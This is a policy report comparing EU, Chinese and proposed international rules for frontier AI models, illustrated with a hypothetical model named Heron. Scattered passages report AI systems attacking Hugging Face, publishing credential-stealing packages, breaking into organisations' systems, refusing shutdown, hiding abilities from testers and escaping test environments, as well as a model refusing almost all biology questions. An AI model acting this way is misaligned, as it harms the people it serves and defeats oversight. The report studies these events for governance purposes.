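| Report | Sends the AI Office its results and reasons | The developer needs no approval, but the Commission can step in |

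The four listed risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, such as targeted deception of voters. For each, the developer describes how the harm might happen. One scenario for Heron would be a novice using it to grow a dangerous virus.

During the analysis, testers have to try at least as hard to get dangerous help from Heron as a realistic attacker would. Under the Code, 20 working days is long enough for most such tests, so testing would need to start by about 1 February. The developer can express its risk estimate in numbers or in words, such as "unlikely" but "critical".

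The criteria are usually tiers based on what a model can do. Heron's developer might define one tier as doubling novices' success at a set of virology tasks, and a higher tier as enabling most novices to complete all of them. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current abilities. The developer must also describe the safeguards each tier would require. When it applies the criteria, it must leave a safety margin in case the tests missed something or a safeguard fails.

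If the risk is too high, the developer must withhold or restrict Heron, add safeguards and assess it again. The developer might give vaccine laboratories access first, since the Code lists access for vetted users as a possible safeguard. The decision covers further development as well as release, so a developer that followed the Code strictly might have to stop training a model. It is less certain how far the Act itself applies to models used only inside a company.

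The developer normally sends its report to the AI Office by the day of release. The report contains the test results, random samples of the model's answers, and the developer's reasons for thinking the risk acceptable. If the office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 working days late, provided it sends an interim version with those reasons. The office might receive Heron's full test results on 22 March, three weeks after the model's public release. The American AI Security Act would give the NSA at least 30 days with Heron before release.

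### Outside evaluators and incident reports

The Code also requires the developer to have independent evaluators test the model before release. The evaluators cannot depend on the developer for money or management, and they must get adequate access, information and time. The developer chooses them and must explain its choice, but it is not bound by their findings.

A developer can skip outside tests if the model is no riskier than one that has already gone through the process. It can also skip them if it searched early and found nobody qualified, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. This second exception could matter a good deal for Heron, because Christoph says very few people are qualified to assess frontier models.

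After the release, the developer must give other outside researchers free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless Heron is no riskier than an already assessed model. The developer normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 working days.

The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. After learning that its model was involved, a developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

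OpenAI told the AI Office about its models' July attack on Hugging Face, but LawAI notes that the Act may not have required it to. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects. The Code and the Commission's guidelines add cybersecurity breaches, but neither is binding. OpenAI did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a library of shared software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. If developers can reasonably disagree about what counts as an incident, the AI Office will probably miss some that it needs to know about.

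### What the Commission can do

The Commission has three main powers over developers of general-purpose models. It can request documents and information. If these are not enough, or if its panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can also request measures, from better safeguards to restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

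A developer that refuses can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion.

When the European Commission evaluates a model, its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand the weights, the source code and any access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the company cannot watch the tests. These powers could provide the white-box access that Charnock and colleagues recommend for the largest jumps in ability.

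The regulation also lets the Commission keep a model off the market in an emergency. Suppose an employee warns the AI Office on 25 February that Heron's classifier fails and that the company has hidden the test results. The Commission could order the company not to release Heron on 1 March if there were an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the company had broken the Act.

That second condition makes the power narrower than the FRONTIER Act's, which applies to a dangerous model even if its developer has broken no rule. However, the regulation sets no expiry date for such an order, while the American bill's provisional orders last 45 days. The Commission must give a company at least 21 days to respond to its findings before fining it, but the regulation sets no similar period for emergency orders.

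The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 and the Commission's powers since 2 August 2026. Developers have extra time for models already on the market when the duties began. In 2026 the EU passed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

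The Omnibus amendments did not postpone the powers over general-purpose models. The European Commission's official text of *Article 93*, which covers the power to restrict or recall a model, shows no changes from the Omnibus.

### The first four months of enforcement

The powers took effect just after a run of incidents. In late July, days after the Hugging Face attack became public, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission opened a confidential whistleblower channel and can interview companies' staff during investigations.

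The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) had already reported them on 26 August.

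More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Many of the questions concerned copyright and training data. Developers of models with systemic risk also received questions about safety, including how they prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model and how they respond to outside evaluators' recommendations, according to Nemko Digital.

In September a Commission spokesman said it was high time developers got their most advanced models under control (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026). The Commission was also building secure facilities to test models itself. In October it was still reviewing the companies' answers, and the requests did not imply that anyone had broken the law. By early December the Commission did not appear to have fined a developer or restricted a model under these rules.

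Four months without a penalty is weak evidence that the Commission will not use its powers. Christoph notes that the Commission opened a case against X within months of gaining similar powers over online platforms, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which rates developers' safety policies, expects the first three to six months to set the tone for years (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

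A shortage of staff may hold the Commission back more than reluctance does. In July the AI Office had 145 employees, 38 of them in its AI safety unit. The Code's drafters had recommended 100 for that unit. The Commission has asked for 38 more people to handle enforcement, but hiring them depends on the EU's 2027 budget. The Omnibus also added to the office's work by having it supervise products that a company builds on its own model.

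### Did the Act reach Mythos?

The duties apply once a developer places a model on the EU market. The European Union defines this as commercial supply for distribution or use there, "whether in return for payment or free of charge", and sets no minimum number of customers, so offering Mythos Preview only to selected partners did not by itself exempt it. An exception covers models still in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, but it fits Mythos Preview badly because partners were using it to repair real software.

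The better argument for an exemption was geographical. Most of the partners were American, and Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos* reported that in early June the British government was the only known recipient outside the United States. If Anthropic supplied the model only for use in America, the Act may not have applied. If a partner such as Microsoft also received it for use in a European office, Anthropic probably had the same duties as after a general release. The access restriction would then have counted as one of its safeguards.

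This became less important on 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Mythos 5 has the same weights, and under the Code, versions with few or no safeguards generally count as part of the same model. As a signatory, Anthropic should therefore have covered Mythos 5 in its assessment of Fable 5, even if no European organisation could use Mythos 5.

Until August the Commission could not compel Anthropic to provide access, so it had to negotiate. On 11 May its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that officials had met Anthropic four or five times but had not reached concrete talks about access, according to tportal's *Bruxelles pregovara s OpenAI-jem i Anthropicom o pristupu AI modelima*. OpenAI had offered its GPT-5.5-Cyber model without being pressed. Joachim Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank, wanted all institutions to have Mythos so that none would be at a disadvantage,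 Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană cere acces la Inteligenţa Artificială avansată* reports.

In late May, Commission officials travelled to San Francisco, and Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The two sides still had to agree on terms, including how much Anthropic could see of European systems while the agency used the model. The US government, which had at first opposed sharing Mythos with foreign governments, also had to approve the deal, according to StartupCafe's *Anthropic va oferi Uniunii Europene acces la modelul avansat de inteligenţă artificială*. Less than two weeks later, the June export order cut off foreign users altogether.

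ENISA got access to Mythos 5 in September, three months after the first selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). It was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

By then the Commission could have demanded access to the model to evaluate it, and fined Anthropic if it refused. But the Act gives European hospitals and banks no right to use the model for defence, so they still needed the consent of Anthropic and, in practice, of the US government.

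### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Mythos also prompted criticism of the Act's main design choice. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* objects that neither the Act nor the Code specifies how far a company must reduce a risk or how to measure the reduction. Anthropic's decision to hold Mythos back seemed reasonable, but another company could decide to sell a model with the same abilities to everyone.

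Companies' own policies give some reason for concern. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words like "severe" without a way to measure them. The scores cover only what companies wrote, so a company with a vague policy could still be careful in practice.

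The Code should help, because its tiers must be measurable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the safety chapter far more demanding than existing industry practice. But a measurable limit can still be too lax. Heron's developer could set its limit at tripling novices' success rate, find that Heron only doubles it, and release the model without the safeguards a stricter rival would add.

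Defenders of the Act can reply that the company's decision isn't final. The developer has to justify its limit to the AI Office, and the Commission can run its own tests. If those tests raise a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, the Commission can demand stronger safeguards. The Act therefore gives regulators more power than a law that only requires companies to publish and follow their own policies.

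That reply is right about the law, but the Commission would have to show that the limit was too lax without an official limit to compare it with. This would be easiest if Heron's developer were much less strict than its rivals. It would be harder if all the developers were equally lax, though the Commission could still cite safety research, because the Code requires methods beyond what developers commonly accept.

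Its challenge might also come too late to protect the public if the company had already published Heron's weights.

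## China's rules for AI services offered to the public

In China, most companies must satisfy the regulator before opening a chatbot to the public, whereas the European Commission may receive a developer's test results on the day of release or later. The Chinese requirement comes from rules, still titled "interim", that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, and six other agencies issued on 10 July 2023, according to Library of Congress' *China* (2023).

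The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China (English text from Lexis China). Article 2 exempts organisations that research, develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. The law firm Han Kun (2023) reads this as also exempting a company's internal applications. If Heron's developer were Chinese, it could under the Measures train Heron, use it to write code and start on a successor without telling the CAC. The developer's duties would begin when it opened Heron to users in Shanghai.

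### From assessment to listing

An April 2023 draft would have required every provider to complete a security assessment before launch. After companies objected, the final version limited the requirement to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. A public chatbot that answers questions about the news easily fits that description, but a tool that only removes photo backgrounds might not.

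For a service that does fit, the process has four steps:

1. The company tests its own service and writes a safety assessment.
2. It sends the assessment to the CAC's office in its province, with supporting documents such as its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its user agreement.
3. The provincial office reviews the application, may test the model itself, and passes the case to the CAC in Beijing.
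4. If the CAC accepts the filing, it adds the service to a public list, and the company displays the filing number to users.

A company that builds a product on a model someone else has already filed can usually follow a shorter procedure, called registration. A company has to wait for the regulator to accept its filing, so in practice filing works much like licensing. The CAC had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, including 238 that year.

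The CAC also looks for companies that skip the process. The first phase of its 2025 campaign against AI misuse targeted unfiled models, among other things, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. By June 2025, platforms in Shanghai had blocked or removed more than 820,000 pieces of unlawful content and taken down more than 2,700 AI agents. Those totals include cloned voices and misleading advertisements, so they are a poor measure of how many developers had failed to file.

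### How a service passes the test

The national standard for these assessments, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but it is meant to support filing, so a company that ignored it would have trouble convincing the CAC. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), an English translation, gives these minimum requirements:

| Test | Questions in the bank | Questions sampled | Result needed |
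|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content, checked by people | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Harmful content, checked by software | The same 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

An answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks. The company builds the question banks itself and must update them at least once a month. The content tests use the model's original answers, before any outside filter changes them, so a company cannot pass by filtering out bad answers.

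Suppose Heron's developer runs the tests before a launch in Shanghai:

| Test | Heron's result | Rate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content, checked by people | 930 of 1,000 acceptable | 93% | Pass |
| Content, checked by software | 915 of 1,000 acceptable | 91.5% | Pass |
| Should refuse | Refuses 288 of 300 | 96% | Pass |
| Should answer | Refuses 18 of 300 | 6% | Fail |

Heron fails because a service has to meet every limit, and Heron wrongly refused three questions too many. The developer then trains it to refuse less often. In a second round, Heron wrongly refuses only 12 questions (4%), but it also refuses only 286 of the 300 it should refuse (95.3%). That is one more than the minimum, so Heron passes.

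The questions a model should answer must cover China's political system, history and revolutionary martyrs, as well as subjects such as gender and health, so a company can't pass by making its model avoid politics. Other countries could benefit from copying the limit on wrongful refusals. No American rule limited how many harmless biology questions Fable 5 could refuse when Anthropic launched it with almost all biology questions blocked.

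The standard also affects development, despite the exemption in the Measures, because a developer that hopes to launch in China has to consider the rules on training data before training starts. A company may not train on a source if more than 5% of the sampled content is unlawful or "unhealthy". It also has to check at least 4,000 items of each type of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable.

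### What the tests measure

The 31 risks fall into five groups:

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Incitement to subvert state power, harm to the national image, promotion of terrorism, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | Bias by ethnicity, gender or occupation |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, disclosure of trade secrets |
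| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, breaches of privacy, harm to health |
| Unreliable answers in sensitive services | 2 | Gross errors in medical or financial information |

Some of these would concern regulators anywhere, but the first group also protects the Communist Party's political control. None of the 31 specifically mentions biological weapons, hacking or a model escaping human control. A tester could treat instructions for growing a dangerous virus as a threat to national security or as content that another law prohibits, but the standard doesn't require the company to ask the model for such instructions.

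Even a company that did ask about weapons could pass with a dangerous model. Suppose 50 of the 2,000 content questions are about weapons, so a random sample of 1,000 contains about 25 of them. If Heron gave full instructions for all 25 and answered the rest well, it would score 97.5%. Suppose 20 of the 500 questions it should refuse are also about weapons, so a random sample of 300 contains about 12 of them. If Heron answered those 12 and refused the rest, it would still refuse 96%.

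Averages of this kind are reasonable for insults and rumours, because one bad answer usually does limited harm, but not for weapons, where a single correct answer could matter. The procedure also lacks tests that would measure how much Heron could help an attacker, such as a trial with novices or a simulated network to break into.

Guidance from September 2025 on incidents after launch has a similar emphasis. It counts serious violations of socialist core values and large data leaks among the more severe incidents, according to Mondaq. Providers should report these immediately if they happen five times in 24 hours, affect more than 10,000 users or might have a bad effect on society.

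### Biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks

Chinese officials have addressed catastrophic risks mainly through guidance. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, has published an AI safety framework every year since 2024. In the 2025 edition, the committee warned that terrorists might use AI to obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and proposed keeping sensitive data on these subjects out of training, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Under this proposal, Heron's developer would leave out such data before anyone tested the model, which might make Heron less useful for work on vaccines.

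TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published on 14 September, has much more on hacking and loss of control. It describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test environment and into real systems. It warns that AI could start improving itself faster than people can predict or control, and calls for work on shared principles for catastrophic risks. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* (2026) reports that the framework also sorts risks into five levels and would have a person approve an agent's high-risk actions. The framework lists foreign export controls and threats to state ideology among the risks of AI.

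Companies are not legally required to follow the framework. In 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar in Beijing, compared it to a ruler that regulators can measure companies against. That may give it some force, since the same regulator handles filings.

Binding rules are starting to cover AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. A policy from May 2026 lists "operational loss of control" as a risk and requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Officials are also drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, which would be the first in the world, according to Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore.

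Other recent measures are less relevant to catastrophe. An October 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI that covers ethics and risk monitoring only in general terms. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that a state-led safety benchmark announced in July 2026 targets problems such as data leaks and hallucinations. Neither the amendment nor the agent policy seems to limit how much a model on sale may help with a biological weapon.

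### Published weights and use abroad

Many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and the filing system does little to control a model once it is published. The test standard defines a provider as someone who offers AI through a chat window, a programming interface or similar means. Publishing weights doesn't clearly fit that definition, and the Measures protect only the public in mainland China. A start-up that built a public chatbot in Shanghai on downloaded weights would have to go through the CAC, but a criminal running the same weights at home or a company in Toronto would not. A published model may also lose the safeguards that helped it pass in China, a weakness that Framework 3.0 acknowledges.

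On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls that would reach some weights. A developer would need a licence to export the core technology of a model, including its weights and source code, if the model met any one of three conditions, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026):

- training with at least 10^26 FLOP
- at least 2 trillion parameters
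- a place in the world's top ten for certain capabilities

Heron would meet the first criterion. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), no released Chinese model was thought to have met it by 20 October, and the largest had used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, had more than 2 trillion parameters. ChinaTalk points out that developers could design models to stay just under the parameter limit. The rankings that count include safety performance, so a model could need a licence because it ranks highly on safety.

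How the draft treats a covered model depends on how it leaves China:

| What the developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use the model through an app or programming interface | No control |
| Runs the model on its own servers abroad | Export, with automatic approval possible |
| Licenses the weights to a foreign company | Export, licence needed |
| Publishes the weights | Automatic approval possible; no control once the technology is public |

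The Chinese approach is almost the reverse of the US order of June 2026, which restricted foreigners' use of a model. China's approach is easier to apply because a developer knows where it has sent its weights.

The exemption in the last row of the table is for technology that has already entered the public domain. A new model is not yet in the public domain when its developer is about to upload it, so the first release might need approval, while every later copy would be exempt. The commerce ministry has promised simpler procedures for open-source exports, including automatic licensing, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). If approval were automatic, officials would have a record of the release but no chance to stop a dangerous one.

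The ministry said the controls would prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. The draft does consider what a system can do when it comes to hacking. It would ban exports of certain AI tools that write malicious code for attacks on critical infrastructure, and require licences for some tools that find software flaws. But the exemption for public technology covers all the AI entries, so even a banned tool would no longer be controlled once somebody had published it. ChinaTalk thinks the controls on frontier models are mainly about protecting intellectual property, which would explain why the ministries worry less about technology that companies have already given away.

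Public comments closed on 15 November, and the ministries had not issued final rules by 20 November, when Akin wrote. But developers have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October. The form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk suspects may refer to open-source releases. Developers have a reason to publish large models before the ministries issue the final rules.

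### The work involved

China's experience is good evidence that a government can check hundreds of AI services before launch without stopping development. Moonshot and other Chinese developers narrowed the gap with American companies while the Measures were in force. The checks also take little labor. The standard requires people to read at least 1,600 answers, which would take one person about 53 hours at two minutes each. The CAC had policed online content for years before it reviewed its first chatbot, so it already had officials who could judge the results.

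A review of Heron's virology would need different people and more time. China's record is therefore little guide to how many such reviews a regulator could handle, or how much they would delay releases. A few years without an AI-assisted epidemic also would not show that the filings had prevented one, because such an event would be rare anyway and the tests barely cover the danger.

The standard requires companies to repeat their own safety assessment after an important change to a model. CSET's translators doubt that regulators can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and revise their models quickly.

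The CAC could still add a test for catastrophic capabilities to the assessment that companies already have to send it before launch. Biologists would need to write and mark the questions, and the test would need a separate limit for weapons, so that good answers on other subjects could not make up for a dangerous one. The CAC would also need the power to delay the publication of weights, because a developer whose chatbot failed could otherwise upload the same model for anyone to download.

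## An international agency to certify national rules

A country that restricts dangerous models at home is still exposed to models that other countries allow. If Beijing made Heron's developer withhold the model's weights but another government let a rival publish a similar model, people in Shanghai could download the rival's. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes an international agency that would check each country's rules. Countries that failed would lose access to advanced chips.

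### Belfield's four institutions

The proposal has four parts:

1. National rules for models trained with more than about 10^26 FLOP.
2. An International AI Agency that sets common standards, monitors compliance and helps countries share research and access to AI.
3. A Secure Chips Agreement, under which members refuse to export large quantities of the best AI chips to countries the agency has not found compliant.
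4. A joint project in which the United States, its allies and leading companies train frontier models together.

Under the national rules, a developer would tell its government about a large training run in advance and submit a risk assessment. In time, the regulator could refuse permission for the run. The developer would also have to protect the model from theft, and large data centres would report how customers used their chips. Finally, the regulator would use independent tests to decide whether the developer could release the model to the public, a step Belfield calls a release gate. If the results were not good enough, the regulator could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.

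The joint project is the most ambitious part. Belfield estimates that by 2030 a single training run could need tens of millions of H100-class chips and five gigawatts of power, which few companies could afford. The project would follow the example of the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allies and private contractors. Belfield ranks such a project above a private or purely national one on five of seven criteria, including safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility. It would leave fewer developers to supervise, but the governments supervising it would also own the AI model they were judging.

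### One country loses its chips

Suppose Heron's developer is in Marland, an imaginary American ally that imports all its advanced chips. Marland passes a law with the duties Belfield describes and sets up a regulator. The agency compares the law with its own standards, checks that the regulator has enough qualified staff, and certifies the country. The developer then imports 50,000 H100-class chips.

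The agency can monitor the chips remotely by sending cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen ones. If a chip that Marland has reported as idle responds late, it may be doing undeclared work. The agency learns nothing about the work, which protects trade secrets. If a fifth of the chips reported as idle were busy, challenging 20 of them at random would reach at least one busy chip about 99% of the time. Training Heron would occupy all 50,000 chips for about 46 days at half their top speed, so the agency would have plenty of time to notice a hidden run of that size.

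Inspectors check the release gate mostly by going through records to see whether the company notified the regulator, submitted its risk assessment and gave outside testers access. In Marland they find that the regulator approved Heron after reading the company's own summary, and that no independent tester had seen the model. Marland has broken the standard even if Heron turns out to be harmless.

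*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests that a similar body could first require the country to fix the problem under closer monitoring, and suspend certification only if the violation continued. Marland's government doesn't want to upset its largest technology company, so it does nothing and loses its certificate.

The countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, including Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, then join the United States in stopping large exports to Marland. Marland can still buy chips for phones and cars, because the agreement covers only about one chip in 400,000. Its developer also keeps the 50,000 chips it has. But if leading training runs keep doubling in size every six months, a run in two years' time will be 16 times as large as Heron's and would occupy those chips for about two years. Marland can regain its imports by having independent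 testers examine Heron and passing a new review.

This sanction works slowly, and Heron stays on sale in the meantime. A 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues would hurt the company sooner, because certified countries would also have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. The organisation they propose would certify whole countries, as some international bodies do in aviation and shipping. Belfield's would also monitor individual companies and data centres, which Belfield regards as a difference of degree.

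### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

Belfield's agency is modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 to promote civilian nuclear power and check that nobody diverts it to weapons. The chip agreement is modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Each step in Marland's case has a nuclear precedent:

| Step | Nuclear precedent | How AI differs |
|---|---|---|
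| Certification | Countries accept safeguards in exchange for civilian nuclear technology | A country can use foreign models over the internet without joining anything |
| Inspection | Inspectors count material, take samples and study satellite images | Inspectors can count chips, but not a model's capabilities |
| Finding of non-compliance | The IAEA's board can refer a country to the UN Security Council | The United States and China, the leading AI powers, both have a veto there |
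| Loss of imports | The NPT restricts nuclear exports to countries without safeguards | A trained model can spread without any more chips |

The IAEA's history shows that intrusive inspections can become normal. Its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and its model agreement on inspections came in the early 1970s. By the time Belfield wrote, 178 of the UN's 193 members had joined the agency.

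*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most of those that discuss an "IAEA for AI" stress its limits, including the difficulty of monitoring software that changes quickly and spreads widely. Belfield replies that although a finished model is software, training one takes enormous amounts of equipment and electricity. That is a good answer for a limit on training, but an access rule applies mainly after training, when the dangerous thing is a file that anyone who has it can copy.

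Measurement is just as difficult. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and inspectors can weigh what a plant declares. Skill in virology has no comparable unit. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that unless an AI agency solves this problem, it will copy the IAEA's structure without the measurements that make it work. The agency could still show that Marland's regulator had skipped a test, but it would have more trouble showing that a test the regulator ran was too easy.

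Nuclear inspectors also depend on consent. The Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA its broadest access, is voluntary, so the most worrying countries can decline it. In 1993 North Korea refused a special inspection of two sites, and the IAEA reported the country to the Security Council. North Korea left the NPT ten years later and tested a bomb in 2006. Belfield still considers the IAEA a success overall, and one failure is weak evidence against a system that most other countries have obeyed.

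The politics of the 1940s may be a better guide to China's likely reaction. According to one study Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a US proposal for international control of nuclear technology, as an attempt to preserve American dominance. By the same account, the NPT became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop others getting the bomb. Belfield expects the AI agency to start with American allies and without China, which could then see the chip agreement much as Moscow saw the Baruch Plan. Certification would at least give China a way to get chips that export controls now deny it.

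### A treaty that pauses a model after a failed test

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a "conditional AI safety treaty", in which the response to a dangerous model comes during development:

| | Belfield's plan | Conditional AI safety treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | About 10^26 FLOP | A computation threshold that national AI safety institutes set and revise |
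| Evaluators | Independent testers working with national regulators | The institutes or other public bodies, with grey-box or white-box access |
| After a failed evaluation | The regulator can block release | The country must pause the model's development |
| Pressure on countries | Access to advanced chips | Not settled; trade and shared benefits look most promising to the authors |
| China | Probably outside at first | Must take part |

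The paper doesn't propose a figure for the threshold. The thresholds in other treaty proposals it reviews range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, so Heron would be above all of them. The treaty would ideally cover military models too.

Its evaluators would test Heron at intervals during training. If they found halfway through that it could help novices make a biological weapon, Marland would have to stop the run. An ordinary release gate would let the company finish training Heron.

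Under the treaty, the institutes must also be convinced that the risk is acceptable, so the absence of a bad result isn't enough. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's view that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. The institutes might therefore have to pause every model above the threshold if they applied the standard strictly, while accepting a few clean tests could let a dangerous model continue. The treaty doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be or what a developer must show before resuming.

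### What countries would have to agree on

A limit on training can be a single number that inspectors check against chips, electricity and time. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would check such a limit by continuously monitoring chip use. An access rule requires agreement on more things, and some are much harder to check.

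Countries first need common tests. Suppose the model Heron needs 60 million tokens of text to complete a simulated cyberattack. It would look harmless in a country that stops each attempt at 10 million tokens and dangerous in one that allows 100 million. Inspectors could check the token limit in the records, but they would find it harder to judge how thorough the testers were, since careless testing can make a dangerous model look safe. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) report in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that in a 2025 international exercise, software that scored AI agents' behaviour was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A country could therefore run the agreed test and still miss a danger to its own population.

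They also need to recognise each other's results. If ten countries each examined Heron for 20 working days, one after another, the reviews would take about nine months. Testing in parallel would be faster, but the company would have to support ten teams at once and give foreign governments access to its most sensitive systems. Scholefield and colleagues cite the view that institutes may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from their own country, so other countries would have to rely on those results. Without a common system, ten countries would need 45 two-way agreements to recognise each other's tests.

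Ordinary laboratories already have such a system. National accreditation bodies assess one another through an international arrangement called ILAC, so that a test in one country can count in another. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses membership of such arrangements as one indicator of a country's capacity for cross-border AI enforcement. Checking whether Marland accepts a British certificate is easy, because acceptance is a written legal decision. But checking whether the certificate deserves acceptance is harder than checking a training limit, because an inspector would have to repeat at least some of the tests.

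Users abroad need the same protection as users at home. China's Measures protect the public in mainland China, and other countries could also write rules that let a company sell a less restricted model to foreigners. The June export order did the opposite and cut foreigners off from Fable 5. A workable agreement might require the same safeguards for the public everywhere and let certified countries vet their own biologists for trusted access.

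An agency could verify restrictions on public services more easily than a limit on training. An inspector could open accounts in several countries, send the same requests and compare the answers, without entering a data centre. Trusted access would be harder to check because the agency would need to see how Marland vets its biologists, and even complete records wouldn't show whether somebody had borrowed an approved scientist's login.

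If Marland let the company publish Heron's weights, inspectors would notice at once, but too late to stop copies from spreading. Hatz notes that released weights have no direct nuclear parallel. A chip embargo might delay Heron's successor but would do little about copies already running elsewhere. Countries would therefore have to agree on when a developer may publish weights, and inspectors would have to review that decision before publication. A limit on training needs less foresight because it can prevent the model from existing.

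### How far governments had gone by December 2026

Nobody had created an agency like the one Belfield proposed. The closest equivalent was a network of national testing institutes, founded in November 2024. Its ten members, which do not include China, are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The network has moved towards technical work. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guidance on good practice, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance explains how to choose benchmarks, get the best performance out of a model and make results comparable, which is useful groundwork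 for common tests. But it covers automated evaluations, as the Australian government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) shows, so a trial of how much Heron helps novices in a laboratory would need separate guidance. The guidance is also only advice, so members don't have to accept one another's results.

Members have tested models together in three published exercises, the latest in July 2025. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote new tests on fraud and phishing for the third, but the records don't show Kenya or Canada running a model in any of them. They may have chosen those roles, but a country that has never run the tests itself is poorly placed to challenge another country's certificate. The United States took no part in the third exercise. In February 2026, NIST (2026), CAISI's parent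 agency, said CAISI would use the network to advocate for American interests as well as good measurement.

Countries have also cooperated in pairs, as Britain and the United States did on Kimi K3. Microsoft's May agreement with CAISI has a British counterpart, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. Britain and Australia agreed to exchange staff and research.

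Governments have made less progress in deciding which results should stop a release. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, they planned to propose common thresholds for severe risk in time for the next summit, in France. That summit ended in February 2025 without any common thresholds.

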